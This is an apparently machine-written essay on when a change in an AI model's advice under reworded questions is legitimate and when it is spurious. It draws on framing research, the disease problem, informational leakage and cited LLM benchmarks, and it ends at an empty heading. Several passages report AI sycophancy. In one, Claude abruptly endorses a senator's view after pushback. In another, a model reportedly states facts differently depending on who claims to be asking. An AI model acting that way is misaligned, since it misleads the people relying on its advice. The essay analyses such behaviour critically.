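# Legitimate and Spurious Context-Sensitivity in Strategic Advice

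## What a changed recommendation can and cannot show

Strategic advice recommends a policy or course of action when the outcome depends on uncertain facts and on what other people do. It is context-sensitive if the recommendation varies with the wording of the question, who asks it, or what that person says during the conversation. Some context-sensitivity is desirable. For example, a lawyer who learns that the client has already signed the contract should advise differently. But a recommendation can also change for no good reason, and an observer who sees only that it changed can't tell whether the change was justified.

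Suppose a legislative aide asks an AI model whether AI developers should have to pass an outside safety test before they release a new model. The answer is yes, because a developer should not be the only judge of its own product. A second aide asks the same AI model whether the government should block new releases until an outside body has cleared them. The answer is no, because blocking would delay useful products and favour large firms. Yet under both rules, a product goes on sale if it passes and not otherwise. The adviser may be unreliable, but these two answers alone do not establish that.

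Legislators and officials do use AI models in this way. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group in which 27% of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes a congressional subcommittee that used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write members' questions. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used such tools for a second opinion. Danh's *AI in government?* (2025) reports that one of the questions Kristersson asked them was whether the government should "think the complete opposite".

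### Comparing answers without an answer key

The adviser is the person or AI model that gives the recommendation, and the evaluator is whoever judges the adviser's recommendations. A decision problem consists of a person's options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and the aims by which that person judges the outcomes. For the aides, the options might be a mandatory test, a voluntary one and no rule at all. The outcomes include a dangerous release and a months-long delay for a harmless product, and the aims determine how much delay is acceptable to avert one accident. A frame is one of several ways of describing a question or its options. For example, "pass a test before release" and "no release without clearance" are two frames.

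In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) use a simpler notation for choices between two alternatives. They write a decision problem as d = (a, b, S), where a and b are the alternatives and S is the context, and use Q(d) for the set of all statements in ordinary language that express d. An evaluator who compares the answers to two prompts, q and q′, usually assumes that both belong to Q(d). Often the dispute is entirely about whether they do, and description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a decision problem should get the same answer, cannot settle it.

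Evaluators rely on such comparisons because they have no better way to judge the advice. Someone grading a weather forecast can check it against the next day's weather. But suppose the legislature requires the safety test and five years pass without a serious accident. The test may have kept a dangerous system off the market, or perhaps no developer was about to release one. To tell whether the advice was right, the evaluator would need to know what would have happened in the same country over those five years without the requirement, which nobody can observe. Countries that didn't require the test provide a little evidence, but they differ in many other ways, and developers sell the same products in most of them.

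Researchers sometimes use a substitute for the missing outcome. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six AI models 15 Romanian law proposals and had them write the most likely official justification for each. An AI judge scored the results against the real explanatory memoranda, and the three best models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 for closeness. So these models can predict fairly well how the sponsors of a law will defend it. The scores don't measure whether the law was a good idea, and an adviser would have earned no credit for sound objections to it.

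An evaluator can, however, compare two answers from the same adviser without knowing how the world would have turned out. Software engineers have long tested programs this way and call it metamorphic testing. Someone who does not know the sine of 37 degrees can still know that it equals the sine of 143 degrees, so a program that prints two clearly different numbers has a bug. Similarly, if questions q and q′ both express decision d, and d has exactly one best option, then an adviser who recommends a in reply to q and b in reply to q′ has given at least one wrong answer. The comparison does not show which answer is wrong. If either condition fails, it does not show that there is a mistake at all.

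Vardi and Sedoc applied the method to 100 everyday and professional choices that have no verifiable answer, such as whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat hall or 750 in a 1,000-seat hall. They asked seven AI models about each choice and repeated the question ten times. Then they reworded it by swapping the order of the options, asking which was worse instead of which was better, or replacing a detail of the context with a similar one. Depending on the model, between 25 and 81 of the 100 recommendations reversed at least once. The test was severe, since a single reversal in about fourteen attempts counted as a failure. Still, on the ticket question, two models that reported 100% confidence reversed their recommendations both when the question was repeated and when it was reworded.

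That count includes changes caused by sampling noise as well as by rewording, because an AI model picks its words partly by chance and can give different answers to the same prompt. Evaluators can measure this noise by repeating each prompt. From here on, "a changed recommendation" means a difference that exceeds the noise.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's recommendation much more often than repeating the prompt does. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 240 scenarios from medicine, finance, careers and consumer law, and stated the same odds once as a gain (a 60% chance of the good outcome) and once as a loss (a 40% chance of not getting it). In an experiment with three models, answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, while answers to the two different wordings disagreed in 34.32%. When the prompt gave both percentages,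 switching from gain to loss wording changed the recommendation in only 6.68% of cases, about the same rate as for repeats of one wording.

*Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) quotes Kent Roe, a South Dakota state representative who runs all his bill drafts through an AI model. Roe repeats a question ten times and trusts the result if about nine of the answers are very similar. This is a sensible check, but only for sampling noise. An adviser that answers yes to the "test" question all ten times and no to the "block" question all ten times would pass the check on both questions.

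An evaluator also has to decide how different two answers must be to count as a changed recommendation. The models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues could answer yes, no or uncertain. In the main run, with seven models, switching from gain to loss wording changed the answer in 32.41% of cases, but reversed it, from yes to no or from no to yes, in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no". On this evidence, a reversal like the one the two aides got is a rare kind of change. An evaluator who counted only reversals would call these models stable, but an aide who reads "uncertain" will probably write a different memo from one who reads "no".

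### Spurious changes and missed changes

A change in recommendation is legitimate if a difference between the two decision problems, or in the information given, justifies it, and spurious if no such difference does. A missed change is a failure in which the recommendation stays the same although a relevant difference means it should change.

| | The recommendation changes | The recommendation stays the same |
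|---|---|---|
| **A relevant difference calls for another answer** | legitimate change | missed change |
| **No relevant difference** | spurious change | correct |

Vardi and Sedoc allow for legitimate changes in advice by treating narrower contexts separately from rewordings. They do not count a general preference for option a as wrong if the adviser prefers option b in a special case. The reversal marks a condition under which the general advice no longer holds. An adviser could, without contradiction, favour the outside safety test for AI developers as a group and oppose it for a university laboratory that releases small research models.

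An adviser could recommend the outside test whatever anyone asks, even when an aide mentions that the only laboratory able to run the test has a two-year queue, or that the test passed every dangerous system in a trial. Rewording the question will never expose this flaw, so an evaluator who only counts changed recommendations will give the adviser a perfect score. To detect the flaw, the evaluator also needs pairs of questions that differ in something important, and must know beforehand that the difference calls for a new answer. Such pairs are harder to write than paraphrases, which may be why so many tests use only paraphrases.

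*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses both kinds of pair to test AI models that judge, under a written policy, whether another AI system behaved safely. One part of the test uses rewrites that three annotators certified as equivalent, so the verdict should not change. Another part replaces a strict policy with a lenient one, which is a real difference. The equivalent rewrites still caused extra verdict reversals in some judges. The ranking of the judges also changed with the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewrites under one policy and the most sensitive under another. A good result on medical questions would therefore be weak evidence about the same model's advice on safety tests.

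Generalising from one sort of rewording to another can be just as misleading. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares a model before and after training on moral argument. The training made the model less sensitive to one irrelevant feature, the order of the options, but had almost no effect on its sensitivity to another, which side was telling the story. When the experimenters reversed the order of the options, the model changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% afterwards. On personal conflicts told from each side in turn, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards.

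### Four explanations of a change

When a recommendation changes by more than noise would explain, an evaluator still has to find out why. The change may not be simply an error if the wording carried information, the asker's opinion counted as evidence, the asker's role differed, or several answers were acceptable.

All of them are relevant to a conversation that US senator Bernie Sanders published on 19 March 2026. Sanders asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, whether there should be a moratorium on AI data centres. Claude recommended strict rules on the collection and use of data instead. Sanders objected that such safeguards would not come soon because AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent them, and asked again. Claude replied that he was "absolutely right", that it had been "naive about the political reality", and that a moratorium was a pragmatic response.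 Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) treats the reversal as a textbook case of sycophancy, which means giving the asker's opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence.

That verdict is too quick, because the objection did contain information. IBTimes UK cites the $100 million that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced for a political committee against strict AI regulation. If targeted rules cannot pass, the senator can choose only between a moratorium and nothing, and a new recommendation may well be correct. But the same money would presumably be spent against a moratorium too, and Claude did not mention this. So the information justifies reconsidering the question, but hardly justifies the confidence of the second answer. With the two aides, the information would be less explicit. An aide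 who writes "block" may have a harsher bill in mind than one who writes "pass a test", and an attentive adviser could infer this from the wording.

Sanders had also stated his opinion publicly. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reported his endorsement three months before the video, and *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reported the bill that followed six days after the video. Senators' views of what Congress will pass are decent evidence, since they are well placed to know, but their views on whether a moratorium is good policy are much weaker evidence. The second question to Claude combined these two kinds of view.

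Advice about what to do may also differ with the asker's role, because people in different roles have different options. A senator can introduce a bill, a local planning officer may be able to refuse a permit, and the head of a data-centre company can do neither. Statements of fact should not differ with the asker's role. According to a social media post relayed by Gizmodo, Claude admitted to large-scale data collection when the asker claimed to be Sanders, and called it mostly harmless when the asker claimed to be Donald Trump. This is a single anecdote, but if it is accurate, role does not justify the difference, because the amount of data a company collects is the same whoever asks.

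The closest documented case to the running example shows how easily these explanations can be confused. For AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a study of AI use in European governments, researchers had an AI model draft replies to two emails about AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU, and both asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The reply to Esken's office described strong regulation as better supported, while the reply to Merz's office described caution against sweeping regulation as better supported, both with medium confidence.

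AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the switch of politician, and adds that similar switches in other tests had no such effect. But the emails also differed in content. Esken's office wrote about competition and the worry that large firms would entrench their power, while Merz's office wrote about innovation and the cost of compliance. The change could have come from the party, the stated opinion or the part of the evidence that each email brought up. To find out which, an evaluator would have to send emails expressing the same worry from both offices, and then emails expressing opposite worries from one office.

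It may also be that neither answer was wrong. In its first reply to Sanders, Claude called the moratorium a tough question with real trade-offs, and on some such questions no option is better than the rest, given the asker's aims and the evidence. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, reports a small pilot with 50 disputes about street design. For each dispute, an AI model had to prioritize cars, prioritize walking, cycling and public transport, or choose a compromise. Across the same 50 disputes, the same model chose the compromise 24% of the time with a prompt by a single author and 48% to 52% of the time with prompts from a collection written by community groups. An evaluator would have to decide how a city should weigh parking spaces against wheelchair access before calling either figure an error.

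## When two descriptions pose the same decision problem

The two aides' questions test an adviser only if they pose the same decision problem. If they do, description invariance requires matching answers. This principle seems too obvious to need stating, and theorists wrote it down only after experiments had shown people violating it. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, points out that the classic axiom systems for rational choice, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's in 1944 to Jeffrey's in the 1960s, contain no explicit axiom that people's choices in the standard framing experiments would violate.

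In 1982 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that a person's choice depends on the set of available options, "independently of how that set is described". Kahneman and Tversky's 1984 formulation requires that versions of a problem that people recognise as equivalent when shown together elicit the same preference when shown separately. Grüne-Yanoff asks who should judge whether the versions are equivalent, the experimenter or the person choosing. In tests of AI advice, the evaluator, who wrote both prompts and wants them to be equivalent, usually makes this judgement.

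Let Q(d) again be the set of statements that express the decision problem d, and let r(q) be the adviser's recommendation in reply to q. Description invariance requires that r(q) = r(q′) for any two statements q and q′ in Q(d). The hard part is deciding which statements belong to Q(d).

### The argument for invariance

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a person should choose depends only on the options, their possible outcomes, the probabilities of those outcomes, and the person's aims.
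2. Describing the options in a different but equivalent way changes none of these.
3. So it should not change what the person chooses.

Premise 1 is compatible with cases where the asker cares about wording, as long as the evaluator counts everything the asker cares about. For example, a senator may care a great deal whether newspapers report a vote to "test" AI models or a vote to "block" them. Those reports are then outcomes, so they belong in the decision problem.

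Premise 2 is true of the world. A treatment that 85% of patients survive does not become deadlier when a doctor mentions the 15% who die. But people have to choose using the probabilities they have reason to believe, and a doctor's choice of words can hint at those probabilities, which is called information leakage. So calling two descriptions "equivalent" has to mean more than that they are true in the same circumstances.

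Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. The premises establish that the same options are best under both descriptions, so the choice has to stay the same only if exactly one option is best. If several are acceptable, a person can pick one today and another tomorrow without making a mistake. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that defenders of description invariance have tacitly assumed both that one option is best and that the wording carries no relevant information, and that these assumptions often fail. The argument for invariance is sound where both assumptions hold, so an evaluator who relies on it has to check them for each pair of questions.

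### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Respondents had to choose between two programmes. A group of 152 read about the people each programme would save, and a group of 155 read about the people who would die. Grüne-Yanoff reprints the results:

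| Wording | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives saved** | A: "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | B: 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| **Lives lost** | C: "400 people will die" (22% chose it) | D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die, so A and C appear to be the same programme. B and D are the same gamble. On average the gamble also saves 200 people, since a third of 600 is 200. A person can reasonably choose the sure option because they dislike risk, or gamble because they can't accept 400 certain deaths. But description invariance rules out choosing A over B and then D over C.

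Each respondent saw only one version, so none chose differently across the two. But the share choosing the sure option was 50 percentage points lower in the second group. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least about half of the respondents would have chosen differently if they had seen the other version. The effect seems to be smaller when the same people answer both versions. McKenzie and colleagues report an experiment with a slightly modified disease problem, where 71% chose the sure option in the lives-saved version and 55% did in the lives-lost version. About 20% of the participants switched.

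The two programmes save the same number of people on average, which is a weakness in the design. A person who cares only about the expected number of survivors is indifferent between them and may pick either one each time. McKenzie and colleagues accept that no pattern of choices would be a mistake for such a person. Someone designing a similar test for an AI adviser could avoid this problem by having the sure option save 210 people instead of 200.

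The disease problem alone is also a poor basis for a general claim about framing. A meta-analysis of 136 research reports, which Grüne-Yanoff discusses, confirmed the effect overall, but four of the ten experimental designs it compared produced no effect. The more an experiment differed from the disease problem, the weaker the effect tended to be. The exact wording of the disease problem therefore matters, and researchers have argued about it for decades.

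### Three kinds of equivalence

The argument is partly about which kind of equivalence matters. Two statements are logically equivalent if neither can be true while the other is false. For example, "an outside safety test catches exactly 60 of every 100 dangerous AI models" is logically equivalent to "the test misses exactly 40 of every 100."

"The test catches 60" and "the test misses 40" do not have the same meaning. If they did, either could replace the other in a longer sentence without changing its meaning. But "the minister is pleased that the test catches 60" and "the minister is pleased that the test misses 40" attribute very different attitudes to the minister.

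Sameness of meaning also doesn't guarantee informational equivalence, which holds when a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame. Acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug, but which name a person writes suggests whether they are in North America. If someone asks whom to call after an overdose, a good adviser therefore gives a different telephone number depending on the name used.

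The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie defined informational equivalence in 2006, and their definition is easy to put in symbols. Frames q and q′ are informationally equivalent if, for every background fact C that matters to the decision,

P(C | the speaker chose q) = P(C | the speaker chose q′).

Two descriptions can be informationally equivalent without being logically equivalent. Questions about outbreaks in two different towns of the same size concern different events, but the adviser may learn nothing that matters from which town is named.

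Description invariance requires informational equivalence, because only this guarantees that the chooser's probabilities stay the same. It is also the hardest kind of equivalence to check. An evaluator can establish logical equivalence by deduction, but needs to know something about how people choose their words to establish informational equivalence. Grüne-Yanoff objects that the 2006 definition does not settle when a listener is entitled to draw an inference from the wording, and adds that no account of relevant information has won general acceptance. In practice, an evaluator can look for a case in which one version is true and the other false, and then ask what sort of person would have chosen each wording.

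### Are the disease frames equivalent?

Several critics say that the disease problem already fails the logical check. In 1995 Anton Kühberger pointed out that its sure options are incomplete. Programme A saves 200 people, but the text omits what happens to the other 400, whereas the risky options account for all 600. When Kühberger completed the sure option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the framing effect disappeared.

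Subtracting 200 from 600 may not supply the omitted outcome, as Mandel (2015) explains in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*. Mandel calls the standard case for equivalence a "proof by arithmetic". It assumes that exactly 600 people are at risk, that A saves exactly 200 and that C lets exactly 400 die, and concludes that A and C are equal. But the text doesn't contain the word "exactly", and in ordinary language a number often means "at least" that many. Someone who says they have 20 dollars for the taxi may well have 25. If A saves at least 200 people and C lets at least 400 die, A may save more than 200 but C can't. A is then the better programme, so a person can sensibly choose A in one version and the gamble in the other.

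Mandel gave respondents a scenario in which 600 people were at risk in a war zone, then asked how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of the respondents, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". When Mandel stated both how many people would survive and how many would die, as Kühberger had done, the share of "at least" readings fell to 24% and the wording no longer affected the choices.

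An earlier experiment that Mandel cites also fits this explanation. It found no framing effect when participants were told that only 200 doses of vaccine were available. Given that limit, most people read "200 saved" as at most 200 and "400 die" as at least 400, and these two readings are equivalent.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Mandel asked respondents for their reading after they had chosen, so some may have picked whichever reading justified their choice. Spelling out both numbers removes the ambiguity, but it also mentions the deaths to people who would otherwise have read only about survivors, and either change could make the effect disappear.

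The linguist Bart Geurts has a different objection, which is that the frames differ in meaning. A person can be glad about the 200 survivors without being glad about the 400 deaths, so one phrase can't simply replace the other. He is right, but it is not clear why this should matter to someone choosing a programme, since the minister's pleasure in the example above does not change how many dangerous models the test catches.

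McKenzie and colleagues think all these objections have limited force. They note that similar framing effects occur with gambles for money, where hardly anyone would read a sure gain of a stated sum as a minimum. They also doubt that a difference in meaning matters unless it conveys different information. Their opinion deserves some weight because the objections would have supported their article's argument that most framing effects are not errors. They also admit that nobody has shown that the wording of problems like this one leaks information that would justify the switch.

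The original wording probably leaves a real difference between A and C, which probably explains part but not all of the effect. An evaluator can remove the difference by writing "exactly" or by giving both numbers. But giving both numbers makes the two versions so similar that they hardly test the effect of one-sided wording.

### Gain and loss wording in AI models

FRAMEBENCH-HPS, a gain-and-loss experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, is the closest counterpart of the disease problem for AI advice. In one scenario, a patient writes either that a treatment has a 60% chance of leading to a positive health outcome, or that it has a 40% chance of not doing so. The loss sentence negates the gain sentence, so the two are more clearly equivalent than the descriptions in the disease problem. Two annotators also checked every scenario for differences in facts or tone. The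 sentences would not be equivalent if a model read the percentages as minimums ("at least 60%" and "at least 40% not"), but this would be an odd reading of an estimated chance.

On average, the models changed their recommendations in about a third of cases, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, gave a different recommendation in 63% of cases. The other six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 22% to 33%.

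The explanations changed along with the recommendations. Three raters, who did not know which wording each reply answered, judged that replies to the loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and were more directive (3.55 against 3.23). The loss wording raised the models' own risk scores most when the odds were poor. The increase was about half a point out of five with a 20% chance of success and about a tenth of a point with an 80% chance.

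Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities in one standard form, a sentence that gives both the chance of success and the chance of failure. The rate of changed answers then fell from 34% to 7%, about the same as for repeats of one prompt. But the standard form turns the gain sentence and the loss sentence into the same sentence, so the models were answering one prompt twice and were bound to agree about as often as on ordinary repeats. The drop is therefore not evidence that the standard form made the models less sensitive to framing.

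The result is still good evidence that the earlier changes were spurious. A reader of either version could work out everything in the standard form by subtracting from 100, so a model that responded only to the odds would give the same answer to the gain wording, the loss wording and the standard form. The models also gave fairly steady answers once they saw both numbers, so they were not simply undecided about the scenarios. Whenever a model's gain and loss answers differed, at least one of them must have differed from the answer it gave when it saw both numbers.

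A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes it hard to defend the changes as a response to information in the wording, such as a hint that a patient who mentions the chance of failure may be worried and should get more cautious advice. They kept the one-sided wording, but told the models to work out both probabilities and to base the recommendation on these and the other facts, not on whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. This instruction cancels any hint in the wording and rules out reading the percentages as minimums. The recommendation still changed in 22.8% of cases, about three times the rate for repeats.

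By contrast, the rewordings in *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a similar aim, are much less clearly equivalent. The paper reports that rewordings which preserve the facts reversed AI models' decisions in 28.6% of cases on average. In one example, a post with a harmful ideology becomes "a post unsafe for people" in one rewording and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. These are different claims about the post, and a moderator could reasonably treat them differently. Another kind of rewording attaches short-term consequences to one option and long-term consequences to the other, which changes when the outcomes occur.

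The results fit this doubt. For the three main models, the value-laden rewordings reversed 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for plain paraphrases. Rewordings that only made an option more vivid reversed no more decisions than paraphrases did. An evaluator who counted all of these reversals as spurious would probably penalize the models for responding to real differences.

### "Should" and "should not"

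*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, January 2026) reports an audit of 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models read either that he should rob the store or that he should not, and had to answer "agree" or "disagree". Elkins and Chun counted both agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" as endorsing the action.

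By this count, with the answers to "should not" reversed, four small open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". These answers can be consistent, because rejecting "should not" is not equivalent to accepting "should". The two sentences are contraries, which means that they can't both be true but can both be false. Someone who thinks that Congress may require an outside safety test but need not will reject both "Congress should require it" and "Congress should not require it". A model that regarded about half of the proposed actions as optional would produce these percentages.

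Elkins and Chun acknowledge the gap and offer evidence that it makes little difference here. Human coders read 198 of the replies and found only one that treated the action as permissible but not required, so the models' replies are hard to defend on this ground.

However, the coders also found that the agree-or-disagree count was misleading. Of 102 replies it counted as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of these the model's reasoning opposed the action. A model might answer "disagree" to "he should not rob the store" and then explain that robbery is wrong. By the coders' count, the models endorsed the action in 34% of replies under "should" and 26% under "should not". This gap is much smaller than the one in the raw count for the small models, and with so few coded replies it could well be due to chance.

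Someone can coherently reject both sentences but not accept both, and this also changes which models look worst. The small models mostly rejected both, which can be coherent. Four models from Chinese developers agreed with "should" in 37% of replies and with "should not" in 79%. These add up to 116%, and no consistent set of views can produce a total above 100%. The excess is only 16 points and comes from 14 dilemmas, so the estimate is imprecise, but it is a clearer sign of inconsistency than the much larger swing in the small models.

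The most dramatic figure in the audit, 100% endorsement by the small models, is even less relevant to description invariance. It comes from sentences to the effect that the repairman should not save his daughter if he must rob the store to do so. This wording adds a goal and a condition, so it poses a different question. Elkins and Chun decline to attribute the result to negation.

### A vote in two wordings

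Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models on two wordings of a voting problem, running each model 20 times per wording. Every living human has to choose A or B, and people who choose B die if too few others do the same. The first wording begins with the reader's own survival and states that anyone who chooses A will live. The second begins with the majority and states that everyone will live if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. Three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the rate for three DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%.

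Wang and Zhang present a table to prove that the two versions are logically equivalent. A comparison of the actual texts shows that each version leaves different parts of the rules unstated:

| Situation | Wording about own survival | Wording about the majority |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, most choose A | you survive | not stated, but implied |
| You choose A, most choose B | you survive | you survive |
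| You choose B, most choose A | you die | you die |
| You choose B, most choose B | not stated, but implied | you survive |
| You choose B, exact tie | not stated, but implied | nothing stated or implied |

With billions of voters, an exact tie is too unlikely to matter, but the other gaps are more important. One wording states outright that A is safe but not that a majority for B saves everyone, and the other does the reverse. Most readers would fill both gaps the same way, so the versions are nearly equivalent logically, but they explicitly link safety to different choices.

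Someone who cares only about their own survival should choose A under either wording, because A is never worse for them. The reason to choose B is to help save others who have chosen it, and whether this is worth the risk depends on how many people will choose B. All the voters presumably read the same text, so if it makes B stand out, each of them has some reason to expect more votes for B.

Grüne-Yanoff describes the economist Michael Bacharach's argument that people rely on shared frames in this way. Two people who have lost each other in a city can meet at its most famous monument because both think of the city in terms that make the monument stand out. A decision problem includes probabilities, and the probability of a majority for B may depend on the wording. If it does, the two versions pose different decision problems even though the voting rules are the same.

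Suppose the models' own answers were the votes, leaving out replies that chose neither option. Under the wording about one's own survival, fewer than 5% would have chosen B, and those voters would have died. Under the wording about the majority, about 77% would have chosen B, and everyone would have lived. In both cases the most common answer was safe.

The models probably did not reason like this. The prompts asked for a single letter, and Wang and Zhang found a much smaller shift in trials where the models could think before answering. Without thinking, the share choosing B rose from 5% to 81% between the two wordings. With thinking, it rose from 0.3% to 25%. If the shift came from a careful forecast of how others would vote, more thinking should not have removed most of it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the trials with and without thinking were not a controlled comparison of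 the same models. But even if most of these changes were spurious, the voting problem is a poor test of description invariance, because a careful adviser could have good reason to answer the two versions differently.

Questions about AI policy often have the same structure. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for an outside safety test has to guess whether its competitors will too, since the delay is a bigger disadvantage if nobody else accepts one. If the whole industry has received the same appeal, the appeal's wording is some evidence of how the competitors will respond.

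## What the wording of a question can reveal

The wording of an appeal to a whole industry is unusual because it can affect how many firms comply. Most wording doesn't affect the facts, but it can still be evidence of them. If a speaker's choice of words depends on something they know, a listener can infer that knowledge from the words. When a doctor mentions the 15% of patients who die rather than the 85% who survive, the patient may reasonably suspect that other treatments do better.

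In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that researchers' notion of equivalence was incomplete because it ignored such inferences. The argument requires only a little probability theory.

### Late reports from fifty labs

Suppose an official asks an adviser whether to fine AI labs that file their safety reports late. The official mentions either that "30 of 50 labs reported on time" or that "20 of 50 labs did not". The adviser doesn't know how many labs usually report on time. If compliance is better than usual, the problem may be shrinking without fines, but if it is worse, fines are more urgent.

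Say that the adviser, before reading the message, thinks better and worse compliance equally likely. Say also that officials choose the positive wording 70% of the time when compliance is better than usual and 40% of the time when it is worse. Out of every 100 such messages, the adviser should then expect:

| | "30 of 50 reported on time" | "20 of 50 did not" |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliance better than usual** | 35 messages | 15 messages |
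| **Compliance worse than usual** | 20 messages | 30 messages |
| **Chance that compliance is better** | 35 of 55, or 64% | 15 of 45, or 33% |

An adviser who favours fines only if compliance has probably got worse should oppose them after the positive wording and support them after the negative one. This change is legitimate, even though 30 labs were on time in both cases. If the official had tossed a coin to choose the wording, each row would split evenly and both chances would be 50%. An adviser who knew about the coin toss and still let the wording change the advice would be mistaken.

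The same reasoning applies to any background fact C and any two frames A and B. If speakers choose A more often when C is true than when it is false, then

P(C | the speaker chose A) > P(C | the speaker chose B)

for any listener who was not already certain about C. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, derive this from Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to follow in odds. The adviser starts at 1 to 1. The positive wording multiplies the odds by 70/40, or 1.75, and the negative wording multiplies them by 30/60, or 0.5. The negative wording moves the adviser a little further from 50% because officials use it less often.

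Sher and McKenzie accept that the two sentences about the labs entail each other, but point out that the listener also knows which one the speaker used. A listener can therefore draw different conclusions from them, since "the official wrote that 30 labs were on time" does not entail "the official wrote that 20 labs were not". The same applies in experiments, because an experimenter has to put a fact into words and could have chosen other words.

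But leakage does not justify every change in a recommendation. The chance that compliance is worse than usual is 36% after the positive wording and 67% after the negative one. If the adviser thought fines worthwhile only when that chance exceeded 75%, neither wording would justify fines, and a change in the recommendation would be spurious. An adviser who already knew how many labs usually report on time would learn nothing about compliance from the official's choice of words.

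### Cups, dice and research teams

The figures of 70% and 40% are invented, but real speakers have similar habits. In one experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had one with five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that the colours did not always come up as often as participants would expect. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three black rolls are more than the first group would expect but fewer than the second group would. A listener who thought the two dice equally likely, and then heard "black three out of six times", could put the chance that the die was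 mostly white at about 70%.

Listeners make this kind of inference. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2003 study by McKenzie and Nelson in which participants imagined someone describing a glass of water after the amount had changed. Participants were more likely to infer that the glass had been full if the person called it "half empty" rather than "half full". "Half empty" was also the stronger signal. People usually describe containers by how full they are, so a speaker who mentions the emptiness has departed from habit.

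Participants in that study were asked about the glass's past, which may have prompted them to look for a clue. Sher and McKenzie therefore tried real cups. Each participant had a full cup and an empty one, poured water from one into the other until both held the same amount, and then had to set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full, and the same happened with quarters and three-quarters. Questionnaires showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment, so people seem to draw these inferences without trying to.

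The inference is weaker for most policy statistics than for a cup, which has only one obvious past state to compare with its present one. The official's figure of 30 labs might be high compared with last year but low compared with a legal target, and the adviser would have to guess which comparison the official had in mind.

The wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks of the thing described. In *Framing the Problem and Making Decisions*, Duchon, Dunegan and Barton (1989) had participants play supervisors setting a research team's budget. The supervisors tended to give the team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had not. They also perceived different levels of risk. By the usual standard this is a plain framing error, since the team's record is the same with either wording.

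Sher and McKenzie looked at the same situation from the speaker's side. Some participants read about a superb team, whose leading researchers took on very hard projects and sometimes achieved revolutionary results. Others read about a hopelessly incompetent team with the same success rate. Participants then described the team to a supervisor by completing sentences, one of which required either the success rate or the failure rate. They were much more likely to give the success rate for the superb team. So a supervisor who hears about successes has some reason to think better of the team and to give it more money. Similarly, an official who writes that an outside safety test caught 60 of 100 dangerous AI models probably thinks better of the test than one who writes that it missed 40.

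The two teams in the speaker experiment were extreme, though, and descriptions of ordinary teams presumably reveal less. The experiments show that the supervisors adjusted their budgets in the right direction, but they don't establish that the size of the adjustment was right. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leakage justifies the general pattern.

### Recommendations that nobody states

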